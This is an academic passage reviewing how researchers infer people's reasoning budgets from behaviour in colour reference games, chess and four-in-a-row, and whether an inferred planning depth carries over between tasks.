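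## Language: how many rounds of reasoning about the listener

In conversation, planning means anticipating how a listener will understand a word before saying it, and Jacob and colleagues count the budget in rounds of this reasoning. The players in their data cooperate, so there is little doubt about what they want. The observer has to infer the budget together with what the players take words to mean, rather than together with reward as in mazes and traffic. A similar ambiguity arises, because an unusual choice of word may reflect careful reasoning or just a different idea of what the word means.

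### The colour game and one round of reasoning

Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues collected the data for *Colors in Context* (2017) in an online game. Two players see the same three patches of colour, and only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker describes it in a chat box, and the listener clicks on a patch. Speakers adapt their descriptions to the other patches. For example, they may use "blue" for a colour that most people would call purple on its own, because another patch is a better purple.

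The Rational Speech Acts (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, explains such choices in three steps:

1. A literal listener picks at random among the patches that a word fits.
2. A speaker chooses each word in proportion to the chance that it would lead this literal listener to the target.
3. A new listener uses Bayes' rule to work out which target the speaker probably had in mind.

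Steps 2 and 3 make up one round. A second round repeats them with the new listener in place of the literal one. RSA can stop after any round, so it is an anytime algorithm and suits the L-IBM.

Suppose the patches are a bluish purple, a plain purple and a pinkish purple, and the speaker can say only "purple" or "blue". "Purple" fits all three, and "blue" fits only the bluish one. If the target is the bluish patch, a literal listener would pick it one time in three on hearing "purple" and every time on hearing "blue". The speaker therefore says "purple" with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25 percent. For the other two patches, the speaker always says "purple", because "blue" doesn't fit them.

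| Patch | Literal listener picks it on hearing "purple" | Speaker calls it "purple" | Listener picks it after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluish purple | 33 percent | 25 percent | 11 percent |
| Plain purple | 33 percent | 100 percent | 44 percent |
| Pinkish purple | 33 percent | 100 percent | 44 percent |

A second round lowers the 11 percent to 5 percent, and a third to 2 percent. Each round changes the listener's choices less than the one before, so an observer can tell one round from none much more easily than three from two.

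Noise can also look like an extra round of reasoning. Standard RSA models have a parameter β_temp, the power to which the speaker raises the literal listener's probabilities before comparing them. With one round and β_temp = 2, the speaker says "purple" for the bluish patch 10 percent of the time. A speaker with two rounds and β_temp = 1 does exactly the same, so the words chosen for these patches could never distinguish the two speakers.

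### What the L-IBM inferred

After exclusions, Monroe and colleagues had 46,994 rounds of play from 948 games. A third of these were easy, with three clearly different colours, and listeners picked the target in 97 percent of them. They picked it in 90 percent of the third where one of the other colours was close to the target, and in 83 percent of the hardest third, where all three colours were close together.

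Jacob and colleagues used a neural network as the literal listener. Since a speaker could type almost anything, they approximated the set of possible descriptions with samples from another network trained to imitate speakers. They fitted the budgets by either difficulty or skill, and sorted pairs of players into the six skill groups by how often they won.

A comparison of games by difficulty showed reasoning beyond the literal only in the hardest rounds. In a comparison by skill, the weakest players looked purely literal, while stronger players looked like a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who reason about the listener. One would expect both patterns if people reason when it is useful and if reasoning helps them win.

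The models' accuracies give these patterns only limited support. The table shows how often each model identified the speaker's target from the description and, in a separate experiment, how often it predicted which patch the listener would pick. The noise model always uses one round and instead fits a distribution over β_temp for each group.

| Model | Speaker's target | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|
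| Literal listener | 83.3 percent | 80.4 percent |
| One round for everyone | 83.0 percent | 81.8 percent |
| Noise model, by skill | 83.9 percent | 82.3 percent |
| L-IBM, by skill | 84.0 percent | 83.1 percent |
| Noise model, by difficulty | 83.5 percent | 82.7 percent |
| L-IBM, by difficulty | 82.7 percent | 82.1 percent |

For the speaker's target, the L-IBM grouped by skill was more accurate than the noise model by about five of the roughly 4,700 test rounds. The L-IBM grouped by difficulty was less accurate than the noise model in both experiments, and for the speaker's target it was less accurate than every other model, including the literal listener. The finding that people reason only in the hardest rounds comes from the version grouped by difficulty, so it is weak evidence about when people reason.

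The listeners' choices are better evidence that some reasoning takes place. A model that assumes one round for everyone beat the literal listener by 1.4 percentage points, and the L-IBM grouped by skill beat it by 2.7. But the noise model did nearly as well, so the improvement is weak evidence of how many rounds people use.

### Why the literal listener does so well

Jacob and colleagues attribute the similar accuracies to even their literal listener receiving all three colours as input. This listener is trained on the same games as the rest of the model, so it can learn something a truly literal listener would ignore: "purple" rarely refers to a bluish patch when two better purples are beside it. If it assigned the three patches probabilities of 11, 44 and 44 percent, it would make the same choices as a one-round listener that starts from the plain meanings. Fitting the model could therefore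 give a budget of zero rounds for people who do reason about each other.

One description from Monroe and colleagues' data shows how much a network can learn from seeing the other colours. A speaker typed "drab green not the bluer one" for the target, a greyish green shown beside a bluish green and a yellowish green. The basic listener network, which could not see the other patches, gave the yellowish green a probability of more than 99 percent. A round of reasoning lowered this only to 95 percent. But a listener built from a speaker network that saw all three patches gave the target 94 percent. The speaker network had learned that people would be more likely to use "drab" for the greyish patch when it appeared with the other two.

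Even so, hiding the other patches from the literal listener did not make reasoning very useful. In Monroe and colleagues' experiment, a round of reasoning raised accuracy from 83.30 to 83.95 percent. Combining the basic listener with the one built from the speaker network raised it to 84.72 percent.

They explain the small gain by noting that reasoning can both correct and cause errors. In one round, the speaker typed "blue" for an ordinary blue next to a bright cyan, and the basic listener gave the cyan a 91 percent probability. Nearly all the sampled descriptions of the ordinary blue also pointed to the cyan, while the cyan had several good descriptions. A listener who reasons can infer that a speaker who meant the cyan would probably have used one of those, and this raised the ordinary blue's probability to 68 percent. But the same inference also favours a hard-to-describe patch even when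 it is not the target.

The speakers' wording is another reason to doubt that people reason only in the hardest rounds. Comparatives such as "darker" appeared in 1.7 percent of descriptions in the easy rounds and 14.2 percent in the medium ones. Speakers clearly took the other colours into account in the medium rounds, where the L-IBM's inferred budget was zero. The two results may be compatible, because a listener who sees the patches can take "the darker blue" literally. A budget of zero can therefore include a good deal of adaptation to the listener.

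In the easy rounds, reasoning may not affect the listener's choices. If the patches are red, green and blue and each word fits only one of them, the literal listener and the one-round listener make the same choices.

### Skill and success

Jacob and colleagues wanted to know whether players with larger budgets are better at making themselves understood, but they defined skill by how often a pair won. A pair may win often because both players know many colour words, have good screens or pay attention. If only the budget can vary between groups, the model will fit these differences as differences in budget too.

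The skill groups are also imprecise. A pair that would win 90 percent of rounds in the long run could easily win anywhere from 82 to 98 percent of fifty rounds. And a careful speaker with a careless partner counts as unskilled.

More reasoning does not necessarily bring more success. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, prove that RSA's rounds improve a trade-off between expected success and communicative effort, but that success alone can fall from one round to the next. An independent measure of skill, such as how well each player does with new partners, would be a better test.

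### Fitting a level to each person

In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) fitted a level of reasoning to each of 51 listeners and 50 speakers. They avoided the problem of learned meanings by using pictures whose literal meaning is obvious. Their work predates the model by Jacob and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first RSA-type model to infer individual differences in a population of speakers.

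Their listeners saw three figures and a message showing one feature of the intended figure. Everyone knew that only four messages were available, two for kinds of monster and two for colours of hat, so nobody could say "robot" or "scarf". The critical trials were of two kinds:

- **Simple:** The message is "red hat", and both a robot and a green monster wear one. A sender who meant the monster could have sent "green monster", but one who meant the robot had no other option. The robot is the better guess.
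- **Complex:** The message is "green monster". One green monster wears a red hat and another a blue hat, and a robot also wears a red hat. A helpful sender would have picked out the blue-hatted monster with "blue hat". No message picks out the red-hatted monster, so that is the better guess.

A level-0 listener guesses in both kinds of trial. A level-1 listener assumes that the sender picks any true message at random, which is enough to solve the simple trials but not the complex ones. A level-2 listener assumes that the sender tries to be informative, and solves both. The L-IBM's one-round listener is the same as level 2, and the L-IBM has no equivalent of level 1. This gap matters because Franke and Degen assigned more listeners to level 1 than to any other level.

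On average, listeners chose the better figure in 77 percent of simple trials and 57 percent of complex ones. A model in which everyone is a noisy level-2 listener, paired with a similar model of speakers, fits the average choices of both groups almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.997). But it fits individual listeners very badly, because many solved nearly all the simple trials and guessed in the complex ones. The average for complex trials would also be 57 percent if 14 percent of listeners always solved them and the rest guessed.

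Even when Franke and Degen allowed 5 percent of listeners in a single-level population to be at other levels, the data favoured a mixed population by more than ten billion to one. For speakers, the data slightly favoured a population with 95 percent at level 1, where a speaker reasons about a literal listener, but counted strongly against one with 99 percent.

Unlike in the example with three purples, noise could not replace levels as an explanation here. A level-1 listener has no reason to prefer either monster in the complex trials, however reliably it acts on its preferences. Trials on which the levels predict different choices are therefore more informative than a large collection of ordinary conversation.

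*Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) repeated the listening experiment with 254 people, using coloured shapes instead of monsters. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026) reports that the participants again fell into three groups, but in different proportions.

| Study | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
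|---|---|---|---|
| Franke and Degen, listeners | 30 percent | 56 percent | 14 percent |
| Franke and Degen, speakers | 12 percent | 84 percent | 4 percent |
| Mayn and Demberg, listeners | 34 percent | 26 percent | 40 percent |

The two sets of listener proportions are not strictly comparable, because Mayn and Demberg grouped people by their scores while Franke and Degen fitted a model of each level. But they differ enough that neither should serve as a fixed assumption about people in general.

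### What the levels measure

Mayn and Demberg doubt that level 1 describes how anyone thinks. In an earlier experiment, they told people that the sender was a simple computer program that did not choose its messages strategically. A level-1 listener should solve the simple trials with such a sender, but these people took the messages literally. Level 1 may therefore describe which problems people can solve rather than how they solve them.

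Mayn and Demberg also asked people to explain their choices. Some had picked a circle because the splash of paint in the message looked round, which can lead to the right answer without any reasoning about the sender. Others thought certain objects were impossible to refer to and so always failed the simple trials. They excluded this second group, but a model fitted to choices alone would have had to assign these people a reasoning level.

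People performed better if they scored higher on tests of logical reasoning and of understanding others' mental states. There was no evidence that working memory mattered, although it might seem to limit how many rounds of reasoning people can do.

Duff and colleagues propose that people start with an easy way of interpreting messages and try harder ones only when it fails. In a preregistered experiment, persistence in searching for a solution helped predict who did well. Their model treats persistence as a time limit before guessing, which they also describe as how much a person values accuracy over speed. If so, a low level of reasoning can partly reflect what someone wants, and an observer who assumes that all players care equally about winning would mistake a lack of interest for a small reasoning budget.

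A listener's level of reasoning can also depend on the speaker. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* reports that people read less into a message when they think a child sent it. An adult who takes a child's words literally may be able to reason further but see no point.

Research on language models raises the same question of what counts as reasoning about a listener. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (Jian and Siddharth, 2024) scored the same descriptions with a small language model, Llama 3 8B, and with RSA, and the two sets of scores did not clearly agree. Researchers can also compare a language model's actions with its written reasoning, as *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) does in economic games. When the prompt stated how sophisticated the opponent was, the depth of reasoning in the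 text matched the depth of the action for almost all the models. This comparison would be a useful check on a fitted level, although a match shows only that the text and the action are consistent.

### When a learner misjudges a teacher's level

An observer that assumes the wrong level can also infer the wrong reward. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) consider a robot that watches a person to learn what they want. A literal person acts on their own goals, while a pedagogic person chooses actions to teach a literal robot about those goals.

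For example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is acceptable and is trying to learn whether walking on grass is too. If grass is acceptable, a literal person walks on each surface half the time, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking grass is as likely to be acceptable as not, and then sees the person walk on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it puts the chance that grass is acceptable at 33 percent. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it puts the chance at zero. This second assumption can make the robot certain of something false if the person was actually literal and happened to take the pavement. Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

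Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the combinations are:

1. a pedagogic person and a robot that assumes so;
2. a pedagogic person and a robot that assumes a literal one;
3. a literal person and a robot that assumes so;
4. a literal person and a robot that assumes a pedagogic one.

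The proof also covers any other pair of neighbouring levels. But it ranks final results, and the second combination does better than the fourth partly because a pedagogic person gives better demonstrations, so the proof does not show that a wrong assumption always does more harm in one direction than in the other.

They tested the ranking on demonstrations by 60 people in a grid with a goal and three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some people only earned points for themselves, while others knew that a learner would see what they did. The robot's inferences were clearly worse when it treated literal people as teachers than when it treated teachers as literal. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, the robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately if it took them literally, although this difference was not statistically significant.

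Part of the reason is that only 70.0 percent of the people asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of a pedagogic robot, which assumes that people are teaching, fell by ten percentage points to 90 percent, while a literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

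A model fitted to the teachers' level of reasoning mixed literal and pedagogic actions. It predicted their behaviour much better than the literal or pedagogic model alone, but a robot that used it inferred the reward no more accurately.

Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model that predicts actions better can be worse at inferring goals. The example has two goals and three actions, and only one action is compatible with both goals. One model gives nine observed actions four times the probability that another does, but it gives the true goals a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). It predicts better only because of an action that already reveals the goal, and it is less accurate about the ambiguous action. For a robot that needs to know what someone wants, the choice of model matters only for the ambiguous action.

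## Chess and other board games

In board games, it is usually clear what an agent wants, because nearly every player is trying to win. But a player can find a good move either by looking further ahead or by judging positions better, and the observer sees only the move. Estimating how far a player looks ahead therefore depends on an accurate model of how the player judges positions.

### How Monte Carlo tree search uses its budget

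In the Monte Carlo tree search that Jacob and colleagues use to model chess players, a neural network guides the search with two estimates. The move prior, π₀, is the probability that a human player would choose each move, and the value function predicts how the game will end from a given position. Adding a node takes three steps:

1. From the current position, the search follows the move a with the highest score, Q(a) + β_puct · π₀(a) · √N / (N(a) + 1). It repeats this at each position until it reaches one that is not yet in the tree.
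2. The value function evaluates the new position.
3. The search updates the average value of every move on the path that led there.

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, N(a) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position. The second part of the score favours moves that people often play and the search has rarely examined. The exploration constant, β_puct, sets the weight of this part.

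After searching β nodes, the player picks a move at random, with higher probabilities for moves that have a high prior or a high average value. The prior matters less as the tree grows, and the probabilities roughly follow each move's share of the visits.

Suppose a player can either capture a pawn or retreat. The prior gives the capture 80 percent and the retreat 20 percent. Positions are valued from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The position right after the capture looks worth 0.5, but the opponent can then trap the player's queen, and every later position is worth −0.8. The retreat always leads to positions worth 0.1. The table shows how the search proceeds if β_puct = 1, unexamined moves count as 0, and the search first visits the move with the higher prior.

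| Nodes | Visits to the capture | Visits to the retreat | Average value of the capture | Average value of the retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | not examined |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.15 | not examined |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −0.37 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | −0.48 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | −0.67 | 0.10 |

The search finds the trap at the second node, but the retreat becomes the top-ranked move only at the seventh because the capture has a much higher prior. So a player with a small budget will usually lose the queen, and one with a budget of 100 will usually keep it.

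In real chess, the preferred move can keep changing at much larger budgets. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one chess network chose the same move with 600 search visits as with 10,000 in only 72.4 percent of positions. Each doubling of the visits added about 81 points to its Elo rating, a lead that gives a player an expected score of about 61 percent. Moves can therefore carry information about large budgets as well as small ones.

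### Fitting budgets to online games

Jacob and colleagues trained the prior and the value function on about 6 million moves from January 2019 on the chess website Lichess. They fitted the budgets to 50,000 moves from February 2019 and tested the predictions on another 12,040. The players in this second set had Elo ratings of 800–1000, 1400–1600 or 2000–2200. Their games had five time controls: ultrabullet (an estimated length of under 29 seconds), bullet, blitz, rapid and classical (25 minutes or more).

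Without any search, the model predicted 42.06 percent of moves. Giving every player a fixed budget of 100 nodes raised this to 43.64 percent. The researchers then compared two ways of fitting each group of players separately, one with a distribution of budgets and the other with a distribution of β_puct.

| Players grouped by | Fitted exploration constant | Fitted budgets (L-IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| Player's rating | 43.77 percent | 44.17 percent |
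| Opponent's rating | 43.84 percent | 44.17 percent |
| Time control | 43.61 percent | 44.15 percent |

Search clearly helps, but fitting the budgets instead of fixing them at 100 led to at most 64 more correct predictions on the 12,040 test moves. Accuracy was almost the same for all three groupings, so most of the gain may come from letting the budget vary at all, rather than from knowing a player's rating or time control. Fitting one distribution to everyone would have tested this, but the researchers do not report such a fit.

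The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, as expected if the budgets measure how much people think. The first two trends are not really independent, though, because online players mostly face opponents of similar strength.

The fitted exploration constant showed a similar but weaker trend, with lower values for stronger players and longer games. A player with a very high β_puct follows the prior, while one with β_puct = 0 trusts only the values found by the search. In the queen-trap example, the capture receives six of the first ten visits when β_puct is raised from 1 to 3, the same share as after five nodes with β_puct = 1. In this position, an observer could therefore mistake a player who distrusts the search for one who searches half as much. Together, the two trends are good evidence that stronger players depart from the prior toward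 moves that score better in the search, but weaker evidence about how many positions those players examine.

The researchers learned the value function first and held it fixed while they fitted the budgets, rather than fitting the goal and the budget jointly. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the L-IBM can separate what people want from how much they plan. All the groups also share one value function, so if stronger players judge positions better, the L-IBM can represent this only as a larger budget.

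### What a budget means when the prior imitates people

The shared prior raises a similar problem, because it is based on a mixture of strong and weak players and is the same whoever is playing. A group's budget is then the amount of search that best turns the typical player's moves into that group's moves. If a strong player recognises the queen trap at a glance, and their own prior gives the retreat a probability of 80 percent, they would favour the retreat without searching. An observer who assumed the shared prior would have to infer a budget of at least seven nodes to explain the same preference.

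Search improves move prediction much less when the prior already accounts for the players' strength. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess system trained on 91 million blitz games with both players' ratings as input. Allie predicted 55.7 percent of moves without search and 55.9 percent with it, and search helped mainly at ratings of 2300 and above. These accuracies are not comparable with those of Jacob and colleagues, because Allie has a larger network and its test left out opening moves and moves made with little time left. But the small gain from search suggests that some of the budget inferred for stronger players in the L-IBM experiment may reflect better intuition rather than more search.

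Accuracy can also understate how much search matters, since in many positions a player would make the same move with or without it. Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie played at a level of 2136 without search and 2318 with 50 simulated continuations per move. It reached 2528 with the same average number, but more of them in positions where people would think for longer. Yet search hardly changed how often Allie matched people's moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a prior that imitates people, combined with search, won more than 85 percent of games against the prior alone, but it also predicted human chess and Go moves better.

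The prior can also account for the effect of time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares two networks that imitate human moves, only one of which takes the clock as an input. When players were critically short of time, the network without the clock played too well, losing 14.9 hundredths of a pawn less per move than people did. The network with the clock came within 1.4 hundredths of the human loss. If the L-IBM's prior had also taken the clock as an input, the inferred budgets might have risen less with the time control.

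Even with a budget of zero nodes, a chess network may look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), researchers studied the network of the chess program Leela on difficult puzzles and could predict the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92 percent accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned habits can override this internal look-ahead. The L-IBM's much smaller network may not look ahead in this way, but a modeller who used a stronger one could count a good deal of planning as intuition.

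It is therefore safer to compare budgets between groups than to treat them as counts of the positions people examine. Elo ratings do not provide a way to convert budgets into such counts either. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) compares people with the chess engine Stockfish, limited to search depths of one to five. The paper calls a strict link between search depth and Elo "highly elusive", and finds that people and engines with equal ratings still play differently.

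Thinking time would be a better outside check on the budgets that the L-IBM infers. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that players take longer over positions where extra computation is more valuable, and that stronger players do this more. If people also took longer over the moves that the L-IBM attributes to large budgets, those budgets would be more credible as a measure of thought. Jacob and colleagues did not test this within a time control.

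### Measuring depth in four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) fits a search model to people's play in a simpler game, four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are quick to learn, but the game has about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, so good players have plenty of room to plan.

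The model evaluates a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a line with room to make four, and giving each kind of pattern a weight. It adds a bonus for pieces near the centre and some random noise. It then searches like this:

1. Before searching, it randomly overlooks some of the patterns, as an inattentive player might.
2. It finds the line of play in which both sides make their best moves according to its current estimates, and considers every legal move at the end of that line.
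3. It discards any of these moves that look much worse than the best one.
4. It updates its estimates and then either stops, with a fixed probability, or returns to step 2.

The researchers fitted ten parameters for each person, including the pattern weights, the chance of overlooking a pattern and the chance of stopping the search. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line of play when the search stops, counting moves by both sides. To calculate it, they ran each person's fitted model ten times on each of 5,482 positions and averaged the results. The estimate depends mainly on the chance of stopping.

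This study comes closer to a joint estimate than the chess experiment does. The goal is still known, but the researchers fitted how each person judges positions together with how far they search.

In games between 40 people, the model predicted 40.8 percent of the moves held back for testing. In a separate experiment, 30 people played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their ratings rose by 90 points from the first session to the last, and the researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. The quality of their pattern weights, measured by how well their evaluations matched the results of perfect play, declined slightly.

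The same increase in depth appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game, who each played at least 100 games. These users started with less accurate evaluations than the laboratory players, and their evaluations improved as well. So the fit can show better judgement as well as greater depth when people have more room to improve their judgement.

### Evidence that the estimate reflects look-ahead

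Van Opheusden and colleagues tested the estimate against data they had not used to fit it. The size of the model's search tree helped predict how long people took over each move, with an average correlation of 0.35. In another experiment, which tracked the eyes of ten people during play, the squares the model considered matched the squares people looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. Squares up to seven moves ahead in the model's best line contributed to this match, although the nearest moves contributed most.

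These results are good evidence that people consider something like the model's continuations, but they do not show exactly how far ahead people plan. A person may look at a square because it belongs to an important pattern, without imagining the moves that lead there.

The researchers also limited 30 people to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose with the time limit, as a measure of planning should, but people did not play better with more time. According to the fitted model, they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search. This is possible, but both estimates come from the same fit, so an error in one could have produced an apparent change in the other.

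In the learning experiment, people played faster in later sessions, so slower play cannot explain the increase in depth. The researchers suggest that experts recognise important patterns more quickly and so can evaluate more positions in the same time. In a memory test, experienced players were better than beginners at reconstructing these patterns after seeing a board for ten seconds. On one board, 84 percent of experienced players correctly replaced a line of three, compared with 42 percent of beginners.

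The absolute depths need more caution. For most people, the estimated depth was between four and six moves, which is deeper than people themselves report and deeper than some earlier studies found. One reason is that noise builds up along each line of play, so the model plans later moves only loosely. Another is that the model stops at random and often keeps searching after it has settled on a move. When the researchers changed the model to stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimated depths fell. People's moves do not reveal how sure they need to be before they stop searching, so moves alone cannot show which depth is right. Estimated depth still increased with expertise under a range of stopping rules.

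### Could better evaluation pass for deeper search?

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, connect these results to a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. Both can lead to the same move. Suppose an expert has learned to value two pairs of pieces that cross at an empty square, because a piece there would create two threats at once. The expert can choose a move that sets up this pattern without looking further ahead. A model that counts the pairs but ignores the crossing may have to search several moves deeper, until it reaches the double threat, before it prefers the same move. The model would then overestimate how far ahead the expert looked.

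Van Opheusden and colleagues offer two replies to this objection. First, they found that depth is hard to confuse with the weights of the patterns in their model. Second, they repeated the analysis with 22 versions of the model, including one with extra three-piece patterns, and higher-rated players had greater estimated depth in all of them.

This makes it unlikely that the main result depends on a particular choice of pattern. But the 22 versions all vary one short list of patterns, so they could all be missing the same ones. The researchers acknowledge that they can never rule out that people use other patterns. A related study, *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, offers a way to look for them by using neural networks to estimate how predictable people's moves are. This estimate shows how much the search model still leaves unexplained.

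The researchers also did not run a full parameter recovery test, which they judged would take too much computation because fitting the model to one person takes about an hour on 20 processor cores. Instead, they fitted the same data twice and compared estimates from different sessions. Depth was one of the more reliable measures. But this agreement shows only that the method is consistent. If the method systematically counted a certain kind of good judgement as depth, the estimates would still agree.

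The risk of mistaking pattern knowledge for more planning is greater in chess, where players learn thousands of patterns over many years. The researchers expect such knowledge to explain more of the difference between experts and novices in chess than in four-in-a-row. The L-IBM uses the same prior and value function for all players, so it cannot represent this difference in knowledge. Its finding that stronger players have larger budgets is therefore less secure than the four-in-a-row result.

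### First-time players

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied people with almost no experience of the games they were playing. In the study, 302 people played games from a set of 40 unfamiliar board games plus tic-tac-toe, one round per game. One model looks a single move ahead and scores each move by how far it advances the player's own line or blocks the opponent's. Another, based on the model of van Opheusden and colleagues, searches about five moves deep. On average, the one-step model gave people's actual moves about 1.7 times as much probability as the deeper model did.

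The deeper model both searches further and has a more sophisticated evaluation function than the one-step model, so comparing them does not establish that beginners look one move ahead and experts five. The deeper model may fit beginners badly because they do not yet know which patterns matter. Late in a game, when fewer moves remain, versions with deeper search fitted about as well as the one-step model.

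The two studies also give very different estimates for inexperienced players. In the laboratory learning experiment, people had an estimated depth of about five in their first session. Half an hour of practice may account for part of the difference, but the models also differ in how they evaluate positions, add noise and stop searching, so their depth estimates are not directly comparable.

### Language models that write out their search

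Many language models write out their reasoning, which gives researchers a rare chance to see a plan before the move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used another language model to turn 9,696 pieces of reasoning into search trees. The greatest depth of these trees matched that of trees a person had extracted by hand in 98.6 percent of the cases checked.

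The models' maximum search depth averaged 1.78 moves, and individual models averaged between 1.00 and 3.48. These depths are far below the four to six moves estimated for people, but Chen and colleagues warn that the methods differ. They read the language models' depth directly from the text, while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's depth from their moves.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the written search determined the move. They compared several models of the choice, all using the same evaluation function. One carried values back from the deepest positions in the tree, and another considered only the position right after each candidate move. The second fitted every language model's choices better than the first. When the two made different predictions and only one was right, the second was right 1,236 times and the first 512 times.

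This result could be misleading if the evaluation function judges deeper positions poorly. The researchers therefore also edited the reasoning of three language models and let them choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 percent of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5 and 4.5 percent. Restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

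The edits are evidence that deep analysis has little direct effect on the choice. They are weaker evidence about any indirect effect, because a restored paragraph may contain a verdict the model reached through deeper analysis, such as that a move is strong. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of what they write.

The study shows that the planning depth an agent displays can differ from the depth that affects its actions. It also suggests a way to test methods that infer budgets from moves alone. GPT-OSS-120B searched larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. A modeller could hide the reasoning, fit budgets to the moves and check whether the high-effort version gets the larger budget.

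## Whether an inferred depth carries over to other tasks

An estimate of how far ahead someone plans in one task would be more useful if it also applied to others. A driving aid, for example, could start from a chess program's estimate for the same person. But several things could carry over. Suppose an observer wants to predict how Maria and Tom will drive, and has found that Maria looks three steps ahead in a maze and Tom looks two.

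| What carries over | What this means on the road | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The depth | Maria looks three steps ahead and Tom two | Each person's estimates from the two tasks agree, in the same unit |
| The rank order | Maria looks further ahead than Tom | People who plan more deeply than others in one task also do so in the other |
| A rule for setting the depth | Both respond to difficulty, stakes and time pressure as they did in the maze | A rule fitted in one task predicts people's depths in the other |
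| The reward | Both want what they wanted before, however far they look | The reward inferred in one task predicts choices in the other once the depth has been re-estimated |

One of these claims can be true when another is false. If Tom and Maria both look twice as far ahead on the road, their rank order has carried over but their depths have not. If Tom now looks further ahead than Maria because he has more time to decide, the rank order has changed too, but both may still be following the same rule.

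Jacob and colleagues apply the L-IBM to mazes, language and chess, but they fit the model to each domain separately and have no data on the same agent in more than one domain. Their results therefore don't show whether a chess player who searches deeply also reasons more about a listener.

### Steps, nodes and rounds of reasoning

Comparing depths across tasks requires a common unit, but the L-IBM measures depth in moves for mazes, rounds of reasoning for language and positions for chess. A depth of two is a lot of reasoning for a speaker but almost no search for a chess player.

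Even when two tasks involve the same kind of search, the same effort can reach different depths. Suppose Maria can examine 1,200 positions before she acts and follows every path equally far. If each position offers three moves, she can look six steps ahead, which takes 1,092 positions. With ten moves per position she can look three steps ahead, and with thirty only two. An observer who counted steps would conclude that she plans much less in the third task, although the number of positions she examines changes little.

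The range of depths a modeller allows also limits what can be learned from comparing tasks. Kim and colleagues allowed depths of 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and 12 to 24 for drivers. If the same person had done both tasks, their inferred depth would have been greater as a driver, however they behaved. Converting steps into seconds would make the estimates easier to compare, but the allowed ranges would still constrain them.

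Ranking people by depth avoids some of these problems. Someone who can examine 1,200 positions will look at least as far ahead as someone who can examine 400, however many moves each position offers. But the model's range of depths still has to be wide enough to tell people apart. If Maria and Tom both look fewer than 12 steps ahead on the road, a model whose smallest depth is 12 can rank them correctly only by luck.

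Noisy estimates also make ranks harder to compare. The expected correlation between two measures is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. Kim and colleagues estimated how much people's depth changes near vehicles, and the agreement between training runs was 0.53 for pedestrians and 0.20 for drivers. If these figures were the reliabilities, the two estimates would correlate at only about 0.33 even if the same people did both tasks and the underlying trait was identical. Researchers would need about 70 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation, or about 290 if the true correlation between the traits was 0.5.

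The real reliabilities may be lower still, because the training runs all used the same data and a person tested again a month later may have changed. Kim and colleagues cite research in which parameters estimated from laboratory tasks had limited stability across sessions. But planning depth in four-in-a-row was one of the more reliable measures when van Opheusden and colleagues compared sessions of the same game.

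### The same people in two families of games

Economists measure depth as the number of rounds of reasoning about an opponent. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014) compares this depth directly across tasks. In the study, 116 students played four "undercutting" games and six guessing games, without feedback between games.

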